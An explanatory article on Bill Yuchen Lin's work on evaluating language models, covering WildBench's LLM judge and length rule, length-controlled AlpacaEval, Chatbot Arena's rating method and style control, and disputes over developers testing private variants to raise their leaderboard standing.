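# Bill Yuchen Lin on open-model evaluation, leaderboards and LLM judges

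## Who Bill Yuchen Lin is and where he has stated his views

Bill Yuchen Lin is a computer scientist who builds tests for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He did most of this work at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle that releases its own models for anyone to download. He also held an affiliate post at the University of Washington during that time. He later moved to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which sells access to its Grok models. He writes on X as @billyuchenlin.

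Most of what he has published on comparing models comes from three 2024 projects. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to grade answers to 1,024 hard requests, picked from more than a million logged conversations between people and chatbots. ZebraLogic is a set of logic-grid puzzles, each with a single solution that a program can check. ZeroEval is software that runs many models through the same reasoning tests under the same conditions.

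### One request, two models

In one WildBench request, a user asks for Python code that goes through a directory and its subdirectories and deletes every image that is not horizontal. Lin and colleagues printed this request on their poster for the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference. Suppose Meta's Llama 3 70B and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet both answer it.

Llama 3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) and run it. Claude is a closed model, available only through its developer's service. A tester who has downloaded Llama 3 can repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later, but outsiders can no longer run a version of Claude if Anthropic retires it.

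WildBench is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A leaderboard is a public page that ranks models by their scores. Some leaderboards don't use a fixed set of tasks. For example, Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by the votes of users who each choose between two anonymous answers.

A program can mark a logic puzzle by comparing the answer with the solution. Other tasks are harder to score. Many different scripts would delete the right images, and another request on the poster, for a "beautiful and poetic" essay on the G20 summit, has no answer key. Scoring such answers means reading them, and human readers are slow and expensive, so WildBench uses an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares other models' answers.

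Suppose that Llama returns fifteen lines of working code, and Claude returns the same fifteen lines followed by four paragraphs about image formats. If the judge prefers Claude's answer just because it is longer, that is length bias, a tendency to prefer longer answers more than their quality warrants. Length bias is hard to identify because the four paragraphs might have been useful. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues try to separate length from quality by splitting a judge's preference into "desirability", which covers things like correctness and consistency and does not depend on length, and "information mass", the amount of information in the answer, which does.

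The remaining term is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. If Meta had trained Llama on the image-deleting request and a good reply to it, Llama's answer would be poor evidence of how it handles a request that was not in its training data. Outsiders usually cannot check, because developers of open-weight models often publish the parameters without the training data. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) describe many problems with testing generative models and identify contamination and other leaks of test material as the worst.

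### From Ai2 to xAI

Lin received his bachelor's degree from Shanghai Jiao Tong University in 2018, with a thesis on graphs of common-sense knowledge, and his doctorate from the University of Southern California in 2022. According to his résumé, he started at Ai2 in February 2023. He joined the Mosaic team as a "Young Investigator" under Yejin Choi, who later co-authored both WildBench and ZebraLogic with him. He then became a research scientist there. His earlier work at Ai2 includes *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, a 2023 paper on aligning models by prompting them instead of training them further.

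Lin's biography on the University of Washington's *Bill Yuchen Lin* page lists evaluation among his interests, alongside post-training (the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant), synthetic data and reward modelling (building models that score answers). He serves as an area chair for ICLR and a senior area chair for the Association for Computational Linguistics, so he helps decide which papers on these subjects get published.

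The date of Lin's move to xAI matters because a complaint about leaderboards means something different coming from an employee of a company that sells its models than from a researcher at a non-profit that gives them away. Public profiles place the move within a few months around the turn of 2025.

Lin's university biography describes him as an Ai2 scientist. It also credits him with a best-paper award from a workshop at CoRL 2024, a robotics conference held that November, so it was still describing him that way in late 2024. By January 2025, his profile on Hugging Face, where most open-weight developers publish their models, listed xAI among his organisations. This suggests he had joined xAI but doesn't prove it, because the list also includes Qwen, the group behind Alibaba's models, and several research projects, so membership need not mean a job. The profile's line on his interests also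 still named Ai2. Lin has since described himself on GitHub as a researcher at xAI.

The affiliations on his papers are weak evidence of when he changed employers. The WildBench poster from spring 2025 lists him at Ai2 and the University of Washington, but authors customarily keep the affiliation under which they did the work. He was probably at Ai2 when he wrote anything dated up to November 2024, and at xAI when he wrote anything from February 2025 onwards. Where he worked in the weeks in between is unclear.

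By June 2026, Lin's profile listed his work at xAI as reinforcement learning for coding. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training reinforces whatever scored well. For code, the score can depend on whether the program passes its tests. xAI's project for coding and agents competes with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). Whether or not Lin works on that project, he now helps build the kind of product he used to rank as an outsider.

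### What he has put his name to

Lin's public record consists of posts on X, software and leaderboards, papers, and talks. Some of these are much better evidence of his own views than others.

Lin's posts would be the most useful source for his views, because he writes them alone and says things in them that a paper's co-authors might cut. But they are also the least documented. The papers, code repositories, profiles and articles that cover the rest of his career include no post of his on evaluation with its wording and date, and no reaction to one. His benchmarks don't show what he posted either. WildBench corrects for length, for example, but that is no evidence that Lin posted a complaint about length.

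An account of his views has to rest on what he signed elsewhere. In rough order of how directly each item speaks for him:

- 27 July 2024. Lin posted an article introducing his puzzles on Hugging Face, *ZebraLogic* (2024). The citation credits Ronan Le Bras and Yejin Choi as well, but part of the text is in the first person singular. Lin timed himself on the puzzles: about fifteen seconds for two houses with two features each, a minute and a half for three by three, and ten to fifteen minutes for four by four. He also named the best closed model and the best open-weight model of the moment.
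- July 2024. The citation for WildEval's *ZeroEval* names Lin as sole author. He states its purpose as a "unified setup" that controls how a tester words the prompt, samples the output and extracts the answer from it. This is a methodological position, if a modest one: scores from different setups are not comparable.
- 29 July to 2 August 2024. The update log in an early copy of Lin's *ZeroEval* (2024) is the closest thing to a running commentary on new releases. It has three entries in five days. On 2 August he added an experimental Gemini 1.5 Pro whose version label, 0801, points to the day before.
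- Undated. *WB-Elo Computation*, a working note under his account, is a plan for estimating where a new model would stand in Chatbot Arena before Arena's users have voted on it. The note is in the plural, "we", so it is less clearly his own.
- From June 2024. In the public code for Ai2's *WildBench*, Lin and eight co-authors write that "LLM judges tend to prefer longer responses", and they attribute the finding to many earlier studies. It is the plainest sentence on length bias to carry his name, and he shares it with eight other people.

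By spring 2025, the computer-science bibliography dblp listed 60 conference papers and 71 preprints under *Bill Y. Lin*, many of them the same work counted twice. A good share concern evaluation. He is the first author of the WildBench and ZebraLogic papers, which usually means that he led the work. He is fifth of twelve authors on RewardBench, a test for the reward models that score answers during training, and fourth of ten on Prometheus 2, an openly available model that specialises in judging other models. He is sixth of nine on a 2024 preprint about memorisation in logical reasoning, which bears on contamination. A claim in one of these papers is better attributed to the paper than to Lin, though he presumably did not object to it.

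*The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2024) is better evidence of Lin's own views than papers with longer author lists, because it has only four authors and he is last, where the senior author often goes. Its subtitle gives its thesis, that evaluation "should not ignore non-determinism", meaning that the same model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. This fits with the concern for controlled sampling in ZeroEval, which he signed alone the same month, and it's reasonable to take that concern as his.

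Lin's talks add little about his views on evaluation. Underline, a site that hosts conference recordings, has a speaker page titled *Bill Yuchen Lin* that lists four presentations. Their keywords cover agents, combining several models, and models that abstain when unsure, but not evaluation. The closest he comes to presenting on evaluation at a conference is the WildBench poster, which is also joint work, with nine authors.

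### His two interests in the matter

Lin promoted tests that he had built. He pinned WildBench and ZeroEval to his GitHub profile, among the few projects a visitor sees first. In the WildBench code, he and his co-authors invite developers to get in touch, and promise to run their models and publish the results. He also maintained rankings himself. Hugging Face's *Commit History* for the ZebraLogic leaderboard lists many edits under his name, including changes to the results file and to the names of models. This isn't improper, since academic benchmarks mostly depend on their makers' unpaid work. But a benchmark gains standing with every developer that uses it, so Lin and his co-authors have a stake in the comparison when they report that WildBench agrees with Chatbot Arena better than two rival tests do.

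He also worked for developers whose models such tests rank, most clearly xAI but before that, Ai2. Ai2 keeps the WildBench leaderboard on Hugging Face beside its own model families, Olmo and Tulu, and a Tulu 2 model is one of the fourteen that the WildBench team used to check their scores against Arena's. Some of the entrants came from projects Lin worked on himself. The example model in the WildBench instructions comes from Magpie, a project for generating training data on which he is the last author, and another example is a model from MAP-Neo, where he is one of several dozen authors.

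None of this appears to have tilted the 2024 rankings. In the ZebraLogic article of that July, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first, and the best open-weight model was from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The early ZeroEval table lists thirty models, none of them from Ai2 or xAI. Whoever runs a leaderboard also chooses its models and tasks, so there could be favouritism in those choices even if there is none in the scores. Still, the code and many of the results are public, and a developer who felt unfairly treated could re-run the tests.

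The conflict of interest is stronger from 2025. On 18 February 2025, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that xAI's Grok 3 was at the top of Chatbot Arena in every category. Any opinion Lin gave on the value of Arena rankings after joining xAI therefore also concerned his employer's standing. He also kept ties to his own tests after changing jobs. The Hugging Face page he shares with his co-authors dates the ZebraLogic leaderboard to 11 April 2025, some months after his likely move, so for a time he would have been maintaining the ranking while working for a company with models to rank. The leaderboard later stopped working and displayed a runtime error.

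## How WildBench judges answers and corrects for length

Lin's position on length has to come from one sentence and one rule in WildBench. The sentence, about judges preferring longer responses, appears in the code and again in the paper, where the Ai2 team credit the point to Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. The rule turns some narrow wins by long answers into ties.

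Dubois and colleagues listed the first version of WildBench, from March 2024, among benchmarks that agree well with human raters but often do so by relying on surface features such as length.

Length is a small part of the WildBench paper. The team worries more that a judge with no fixed standard gives noisy verdicts that are hard to interpret, and they point out that even people find it hard to say which of two answers is better. Most of the design is therefore meant to give the judge something definite to check.

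### Choosing the tasks

The tasks come from conversations logged in WildChat, an Ai2 collection. The team first removed requests shorter than 10 tokens (word fragments) or longer than 3,000, conversations of more than five turns, and anything toxic or not in English. They also dropped near-duplicates and kept only the last conversation from each device, so that no single user's habits would dominate.

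GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus then rated the difficulty of the remaining tasks on a five-point scale. The team removed tasks that all three models rated easy or very easy, and drew 1,500 of the rest at random, keeping the mix of subjects close to WildChat's. Human reviewers removed the nonsensical ones, which left 1,024.

The surviving requests are long and demanding. They average 979 characters, compared with 165 in AlpacaEval, an older benchmark whose 805 tasks include "What is the capital of Australia?" Almost anything beyond "Canberra" is padding, but a user who wants the complete file structure for a business simulation game needs several screens of text. Because more of the length is warranted on WildBench, a judge's bias toward long answers should distort the scores less.

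### Checklists and explanations

Each task has a checklist of five to ten questions. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus drafted the questions, and the team combined the drafts and reviewed them by hand. In one task on the Ai2 poster, a user complains that the chatbot has offered the same faulty spreadsheet formula twice. The checklist covers whether the new formula finds the last matching value and whether it would run in Excel or Google Sheets. For the G20 essay, one question is whether the text exceeds 1,200 words, as the user requested, so a longer answer is better up to a point.

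WildBench uses GPT-4-Turbo as its judge. To compare two answers, the judge first analyzes each one, then lists where they are equal and where either is better, and only then picks a verdict: much better, slightly better, tie, slightly worse or much worse. The verdict comes last because a language model writes text in order, so a verdict given first could not draw on the reasons after it. Readers can also check the reasons it gives.

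Two of the instructions reduce the checklist's influence. The team tell the judge not to limit its assessment to the checklist, so it can still choose the longer of two answers that both meet every requirement. They also tell it to choose a tie "sparingly", so it must sometimes rate one of two nearly equal answers "slightly better", and length seems most likely to affect the verdict in those cases.

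The team tested whether checklists help by removing them. The Pearson correlation between the judge's scores and Chatbot Arena's ratings (1 would be perfect straight-line agreement) fell from 0.925 to 0.905. This is thin evidence, because the paper's main results list what looks like the same correlation, with checklists, as 0.940, and the unexplained gap between 0.925 and 0.940 is nearly as large as the drop.

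### The two scores

WB-Score grades one answer at a time. The judge lists strengths and weaknesses and then gives a score *S* from 1 to 10, which the team rescale before averaging over all tasks:

$$S' = (S - 5) \times 2$$

A 5 means a borderline answer, so it becomes zero. A 10 stays at 10, and a 1 becomes −8. The conversion stretches the gaps between models without changing their order. The leaderboard evidently multiplies the converted scores by ten. GPT-4o led the June 2024 table with 65.3, which corresponds to a raw average of about 8.3 out of 10.

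WB-Reward compares the model's answer with a baseline model's answer to the same request. The model gets +1 if its answer is much better, +0.5 if slightly better, 0 for a tie, −0.5 if slightly worse and −1 if much worse. The score is the average over the tasks, and the leaderboard multiplies it by 100.

Most earlier benchmarks used one baseline model. WildBench averages results against three of different strengths (GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 2 70B), because a single baseline can give noisy or biased results. Mistral Large's score, for example, depended heavily on the baseline. It scored −48.1 against GPT-4-Turbo, −4 against Haiku and +20.5 against Llama 2, for an average of −10.5.

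Grading a model individually costs about $5 and takes ten minutes, while WB-Reward costs three or four times as much. In his note *WB-Elo Computation*, Lin estimates that comparing every pair among 50 models would cost about $18,000, against $250 for scoring each model individually. He therefore plans to derive the comparisons from the individual scores. To "avoid noise", he would count a win only when the gap is at least 3 points, so a model that scored 8 would tie with one that scored 6.

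### The length rule

If the judge finds one answer slightly better, but that answer is more than *K* characters longer than the other, WB-Reward's length rule changes the verdict to a tie. A "much better" verdict stands regardless of length. Leaderboard users could set *K* themselves, and setting it to infinity turned the rule off.

Suppose *K* is 500 and a model faces one baseline on four tasks:

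| Verdict on the model's answer | Length | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | Any | +1 | +1 |
| Slightly better | 900 characters longer | +0.5 | 0 |
| Slightly better | 100 characters longer | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Slightly worse | Baseline's answer no longer | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| **Mean** | | **0.375** | **0.25** |

One tie has cut the model's score by a third. The rule can also help a terse model by turning some of its narrow losses into ties. If the baseline had won the fourth task with an answer 600 characters longer, the model's loss would also have become a tie, and its mean with the rule would have been 0.375.

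The team tried *K* at 100, 200, 500, 1,000 and infinity, and chose 500 because it gave the highest correlation with human judgments. They published figures for only two of these settings, and the difference between them is tiny. Across fourteen models and all three baselines, the Pearson correlation with Arena's ratings was 0.976 with the rule and 0.973 without it. The Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the models, was 0.974 with the rule and 0.978 without it. The choice of baseline made more difference. Among the top six models, the rule raised the Pearson correlation from 0.974 to 0.992 with GPT-4-Turbo as the baseline and lowered it from 0.985 to 0.973 with Haiku.

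So the correlations barely support the rule, and they are an odd way to test it. If Arena's voters also like long answers, a score that matches their votes more closely is not necessarily less biased.

The team's other evidence is that models that write long answers don't always rank high. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B wrote answers of almost the same average length, just under 3,000 characters, but came 33rd and 5th out of 40. Yi-1.5-6B wrote the fourth-longest answers and came 29th. This shows that quality affects the judge's verdicts more than length does, but not that the judge is "robust to length bias", as the team claims, because a weak model can lose despite a bonus for length. A better test would have the same model answer the same tasks briefly and at length, but the team doesn't report one.

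Length correction did affect individual models. The September 2024 leaderboard lists Elo ratings, as used in chess, with and without it. GPT-4o mini, whose answers averaged 3,648 characters, ranked 12th without the correction and 18th with it. DeepSeek-V2-Coder, whose answers averaged 2,580 characters, gained nine Elo points from the correction.

### Predicting the verdict at equal length

Dubois and colleagues corrected AlpacaEval by a different route. AlpacaEval compares each model with GPT-4 Turbo, and its score is a win rate, the average probability that the judge prefers the model's answer. They wanted to know what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as GPT-4 Turbo's. To estimate this they fitted a logistic regression, a standard way of predicting a yes-or-no outcome, to the judge's existing verdicts:

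$$P(\text{win}) = \text{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b)}{\text{std}}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The logistic function converts any number into a probability. The θ terms are the general strengths of the model *m* and the baseline *b*. γ is the difficulty of the instruction *x*, and ψ allows for models that cope differently with hard instructions. The middle term uses the difference in length between the two answers, divided by its standard deviation. The tanh function makes the effect of length level off, so the first few hundred extra characters count for more than the next few hundred. The coefficient φ measures how closely the verdicts follow length for that pair of models. After fitting the equation, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities.

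They then ran a kind of test that the WildBench paper lacks, asking models to answer either as concisely as possible or with as much detail as possible. Under the old scoring, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when verbose. Under the new scoring, it ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%.

The correction also reshuffled the ranking. Most closed models with short answers rose, and one version of GPT-4 climbed 20 places. Several open models that developers had tuned on preference data fell eight places. Dubois and colleagues thought this was consistent with open models having exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers. But Alibaba's open-weight Qwen1.5-72B, which wrote fairly short answers, rose five places.

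They measured a rise in rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. LMSYS (2024), the group behind Arena, measured only 0.908 on 20 top models, which are closer together and harder to rank.

Someone could game a regression that corrects for length by cutting all of a model's bad answers down to a few characters. Length would then seem to explain every loss, and the regression would predict that the model would have won at full length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, the win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ brought it down to 12.2%. The same trick should fail against WildBench's simple threshold, because the shortened answer would be much worse than the other model's, and the rule doesn't change verdicts of "much worse".

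Neither method can make up for easy tasks. On length-controlled AlpacaEval, a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 beat Meta's own 70-billion-parameter version by 44.7% to 34.4%. On WildBench, the larger model ranked higher. The WildBench team blamed AlpacaEval's choice of tasks and the way it prompts the judge. They are probably right that length wasn't the cause, since the smaller model also led on AlpacaEval's uncorrected scores.

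### When a longer answer is better

Both corrections discount extra length. Hu and colleagues give reasons to be careful about that in a study published in the Findings of EMNLP 2025. They measured an answer's information mass by conditional entropy, which is roughly how much of the answer a reader could not have predicted from the request, and then varied length and information separately.

Hu and colleagues pasted GPT-4's answer three times in a row, which tripled the length without adding information, and the judge preferred the original. It also marked down long answers full of broad, unrelated detail. But when they asked for answers that covered all the relevant points, the win rate went up, and when they asked for brief ones, it went down. A prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic together raised GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 70%. So a GPT-4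 judge favors longer answers when they contain more information, not for their length alone.

People liked it too. Hu and colleagues had human raters compare the same kinds of answers, and set their win rates beside AlpacaEval's:

| Style of GPT-4's answers | Human raters | Judge, uncorrected | Judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
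| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

Measured against human preference, the judge's length bias in this experiment was about four points on the longer answers. The judge rated the concise answers more favorably than people did. The length-controlled figures were much further from the human ones, by 24 points in the worst case.

Hu and colleagues conclude that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable. This is a little unfair to Dubois and colleagues, who were estimating preferences at equal length, while the human raters saw answers of unequal length. Still, a length-controlled win rate is likely to be a poor forecast of what users will choose. Human votes aren't free of length bias either. LMSYS found in *Does style matter?* (2024) that Arena's ranking changed after a correction for length and formatting.

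In other cases, the judge clearly favored long answers too strongly. For a request to decide whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 preferred an answer hundreds of words long to the short one that the human raters chose.

Hu and colleagues correct for length by comparing answers of similar length. GPT-4 wrote reference answers in five length bands, from under 200 words to 800–1,000, and the judge compares each answer with a reference from the same band. With this method, the judge came within about a point of the human raters. They used it to check Ai2's Tulu 2 models, which write longer answers after preference training. For the largest model, the training added 8.3 points to the ordinary win rate and 7.0 points at matched length, so most of the improvement did not come from length. GPT-4 both wrote the references and judged the answers throughout, and another judge might behave differently.

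These results suggest that a longer answer is better when the extra text is correct, relevant and wanted, and a character count doesn't measure any of that. In the image-deleting script example, one answer might add the four paragraphs on image formats, and another might add a warning that the deletion is permanent and an option to list the files first. If the judge finds each slightly better than the bare script, and each is more than 500 characters longer, the rule turns both results into ties. This corrects a bias in the first comparison, but it also discards a sound judgment about the warning and the option.

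A fixed *K* is also crude, because 500 characters is about a sixth of a typical WildBench answer but could be ten times the length of a spreadsheet formula. Padding of 499 characters is not penalised, and the rule doesn't apply if length leads the judge to rate an answer much better. Its main advantage is that anyone can see how it changed a verdict, which is hard with a regression across more than a hundred models.

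### How far to trust the judge

The WildBench team tried GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as judges, found that the ranking hardly changed, and recommended using just one to save money. Dubois and colleagues similarly found that judges from the same three developers put five models in the same order. Mistral Large ranked two rivals above itself. These results ease the worry that judges favour their own models, but they are much less reassuring about length bias, because judges that share a bias will agree with one another.

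They may well share it. Hu and colleagues also tested ten reward models, and on average each scored detailed answers above ordinary ones and ordinary ones above concise ones. Researchers still haven't treated the matter as settled. In *Justice or Prejudice?* (2025), Ye, Wang and colleagues set out to quantify the biases of LLM judges because they thought unexamined problems were undermining the judges' reliability. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, ICLR 2026) still singled out length bias in reward models as a particularly significant concern.

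Checklists probably counter only some of the judge's preference for longer answers. They direct the judge to things like whether a formula works, which extra text can't fake. But a list of up to ten requirements also rewards answers that cover more of them, and those answers need more words. Lin and his co-authors measured how checklists changed the correlation with Arena, but not how they changed the judge's preference for length, so the net effect is unknown.

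WildBench is still in use. Stanford's AIMS Lab includes it in a database of benchmark results, with scores for 71 models on all 1,024 tasks, and marks it as not yet saturated, meaning the best models still have room to improve. The database holds the judge's 1-to-10 scores for single answers. The length rule applies only when two answers are compared, so any correction for length in these scores comes from the checklists.

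## Chatbot Arena as a yardstick and how its scores can be gamed

No post by Lin about Chatbot Arena or gaming leaderboards is on record with its wording and date, but his published work treats Arena's ratings as a trustworthy standard that an automatic test should match.

In the WildBench paper, the Ai2 team writes that Arena needs a lot of human labor, can't deliver results in real time, isn't open enough about its data, and makes it hard to test all models fairly on the same questions. They still use its ratings as their measure of human judgment. Lin's plan in *WB-Elo Computation* relies on Arena even more directly. A model already on Arena starts with its Arena rating, any other model starts at 1,000, and simulated contests on WildBench tasks then adjust the ratings.

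### From votes to ratings

Arena can't simply count wins, because a model that mostly met weak opponents would look better than it is. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of estimating skill from paired contests. Each model *i* has a positive strength π, and the probability that a voter prefers *i* to *j* is

$$P(i > j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

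where *R* is the rating on the leaderboard, on the same scale as chess ratings. Arena fits the ratings by logistic regression, which finds the values that make the recorded votes most probable. A model with a lead of 100 points should win 64% of its contests, and one with a lead of 20 points only 53%.

The model also estimates win rates for pairs that voters never compared. If voters prefer A to B two times out of three, and B to C two times out of three, the strengths of A, B and C are in the ratio 4:2:1, so A should beat C four times out of five.

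That inference needs a fair sample of votes and a stable mix of questions. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argue that Arena has neither. The English share of its prompts fell from over 80% in April 2023 to nearly 50% by January 2025. By their count, Arena had also almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, usually without announcing it. These retired models keep ratings based on older questions. They include 88% of open-weight models and 80% of closed ones, so open-weight models are somewhat more likely to have outdated ratings.

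### Correlations over six models

Ai2 compared WildBench with Arena's ratings for hard English prompts, as they stood on 20 May 2024. They did the same for AlpacaEval and for ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions that LMSYS took from Arena itself and that an LLM judge scores. These are the Pearson correlations:

| Measure | Top 6 models | All 14 models |
|---|---|---|
| WB-Reward (with length rule) | 0.984 | 0.976 |
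| WB-Score | 0.955 | 0.940 |
| ArenaHard | 0.909 | 0.925 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.892 | 0.951 |
| AlpacaEval, uncorrected | 0.865 | 0.952 |
| Average length of answers | 0.472 | 0.554 |

The paper's headline figures (0.98 for WB-Reward and 0.95 for WB-Score, against 0.91 for ArenaHard and 0.89 for length-controlled AlpacaEval) all come from the first column. The Ai2 abstract mentions "top-ranking models" but not that there were only six. The Ai2 poster omits "top-ranking" and gives a correlation of 0.98 "with Chatbot Arena", which is also correct for all fourteen models.

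Ai2 had a sensible reason to focus on the top models, since new models will mostly compete with them. But with only six models, a conventional 95% confidence interval around WB-Score's correlation of 0.955 runs from about 0.64 to almost 1.

Whether WB-Score beats ArenaHard also depends on one model, Llama 3 70B. The published ratings put it just below Claude 3 Opus, but ArenaHard gave it 41 points and Opus 60. Without Llama 3 70B, ArenaHard's correlation on the same published scores is 0.97 and WB-Score's is 0.95. WildBench did place that model correctly and ArenaHard didn't, which is some evidence in WildBench's favor, though it comes from a single model.

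Over all fourteen models, WB-Score falls behind both versions of AlpacaEval. WB-Reward leads in both columns, so the case for WildBench's paired comparisons is much stronger than the case for its cheaper single scores. The fourteen models range from Gemma 2B to GPT-4 Turbo, which makes them fairly easy to rank, and average length alone reaches 0.55.

LMSYS was also concerned that rank correlation ignores how uncertain each rank is, so a test can score lower for swapping two models that Arena can't reliably separate either. It preferred to measure what share of model pairs a test could separate with confidence (87% for ArenaHard) and how well the test agreed with Arena on the order (89%).

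Even a perfect correlation would only show that WildBench ranks models as Arena's voters do. That is the goal for Arena's builders, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, who call human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric" in their 2024 conference presentation, *Chatbot Arena*. But voters may miss errors in code, which matters to someone who wants to know which model writes it correctly. Voters also favor certain subjects. Singh and colleagues point to a released sample of 33,000 Arena conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

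The scores of a test validated against Arena may reflect Arena voters' preferences, including any bias toward long answers. Agreement with human judgments is therefore a weak basis for WildBench's length rule.

### What voters reward

Three months after the date of those ratings, Arena's organizers showed that style did affect them. They had a puzzle to explain: GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked above Claude models that many users thought were better. In August 2024, LMSYS added four features of style to the Bradley-Terry regression, namely the length of the answer and its numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists:

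$$P(A > B) = \text{logistic}\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma \cdot z\right)$$

The β terms are the models' strengths. *z* holds the differences in style between the two answers, and γ measures how much each difference affects votes. For length, the difference is divided by the combined length of both answers, so 20 extra tokens count for a lot when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens but very little when they have 500 and 520. As with length-controlled AlpacaEval, the corrected ranking leaves out the style term.

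Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. Some models moved a long way:

| Model | Rank, all prompts | Rank, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 | 2 → 5 | 2 → 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |

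Both Grok models, from Lin's later employer, dropped in the ranking. Plain formatting seems to have lowered Claude 3 Opus's rank more than brevity did. In the ranking across all prompts, it rose only to 14th when LMSYS corrected for length alone, but to 8th when LMSYS corrected for formatting alone.

The corrected ranking may still be inaccurate. LMSYS point out that their analysis is observational, and that a feature such as a worked explanation can make an answer both longer and better. The regression would then count some of the answer's quality as style. Hu and colleagues found the same problem with length-controlled AlpacaEval.

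Arena has nonetheless made the correction its default. The *Chatbot Arena* page on the tracking site LLM Reference lists style control as the default view for text in October 2026. Anyone who validated a test against the default ratings today would be using different ratings from the ones Ai2 used.

### The best of 27

A developer can also raise its score by choosing which model to enter. In April 2025, Meta's high-ranking Llama 4 entry turned out to differ from the model Meta had released. Arena said in a statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Mark Zuckerberg later said on a podcast that the released version had no such tuning and therefore ranked lower (also quoted by Willison).

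Singh and colleagues found that this entry was one of many. They scraped about 5,800 Arena battles between January and March 2025 and traced 27 unreleased variants to Meta, or 43 counting those on Arena's separate vision leaderboard. Google had 10, and no academic laboratory had any. Arena published a score only for the model a developer chose to release.

Several of these researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on Arena and began the study after coming to believe that Arena was showing one of them too rarely. Yuntian Deng, second author on the WildBench paper, is also one of the researchers, but Lin is not.

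Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even when the variants are equally good. Suppose a company tests 27 variants, each with a true rating of 1,200, and each measurement has a standard error of 10 points. That error is realistic, since one of Cohere's entries had a 95% interval of about 20 points either way. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.0 standard errors above the mean, so the company can expect its best variant to score about 1,220. A rival's only model, with a true rating of 1,210, would probably rank below it. The gaps between neighboring models in Ai2's top six were between 14 and 29 points, so an error of 20 could matter there, although nobody has shown that private testing affected those ratings.

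LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. Its best argument is that the inflation fades, because voters keep comparing the chosen model after its release and the new votes are unaffected by the luck that got it chosen. In the example, a standard error of 10 points corresponds to roughly 1,200 votes between evenly matched models. After another 2,000 votes, the expected inflation would fall to 7 or 8 points. LMArena estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

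Singh and colleagues had simulated much larger gains, but their paper is inconsistent about the size, giving about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. Arena objected, rightly it seems, that the size depends entirely on how widely the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had picked arbitrarily. It also matters whether the variants differ in true quality. If they do, testing helps a developer find a better model, as Arena says, though "better" here means better liked by Arena's voters.

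Cohere also tried the tactic in practice, entering the same 8-billion-parameter model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the gap is ordinary noise because the confidence intervals overlap. That is correct, but a developer who can discard the lower score still benefits from the noise. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

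The two sides also disagree about fairness. Arena says that its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and that any developer may test as many variants as Arena has capacity for. It also says it had helped Cohere test nine models in 2025, two or three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, was disappointed by Arena's first response on X, which stressed that it publishes only the released model's score, the very practice he objected to. He wanted each top score to come with the number of variants tested and the scores of those the developer dropped.

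Singh and colleagues likewise asked Arena to publish every score and to cap private tests, suggesting a limit of three variants at a time. Arena committed to neither in its reply. It promised to state that every developer may test several variants, to mark retired models, and, if a developer tested more than 10 models in parallel, to label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes have come in. A company that tests exactly 10 equally good variants would avoid the label and, in the example above, start with an expected advantage of 15 points.

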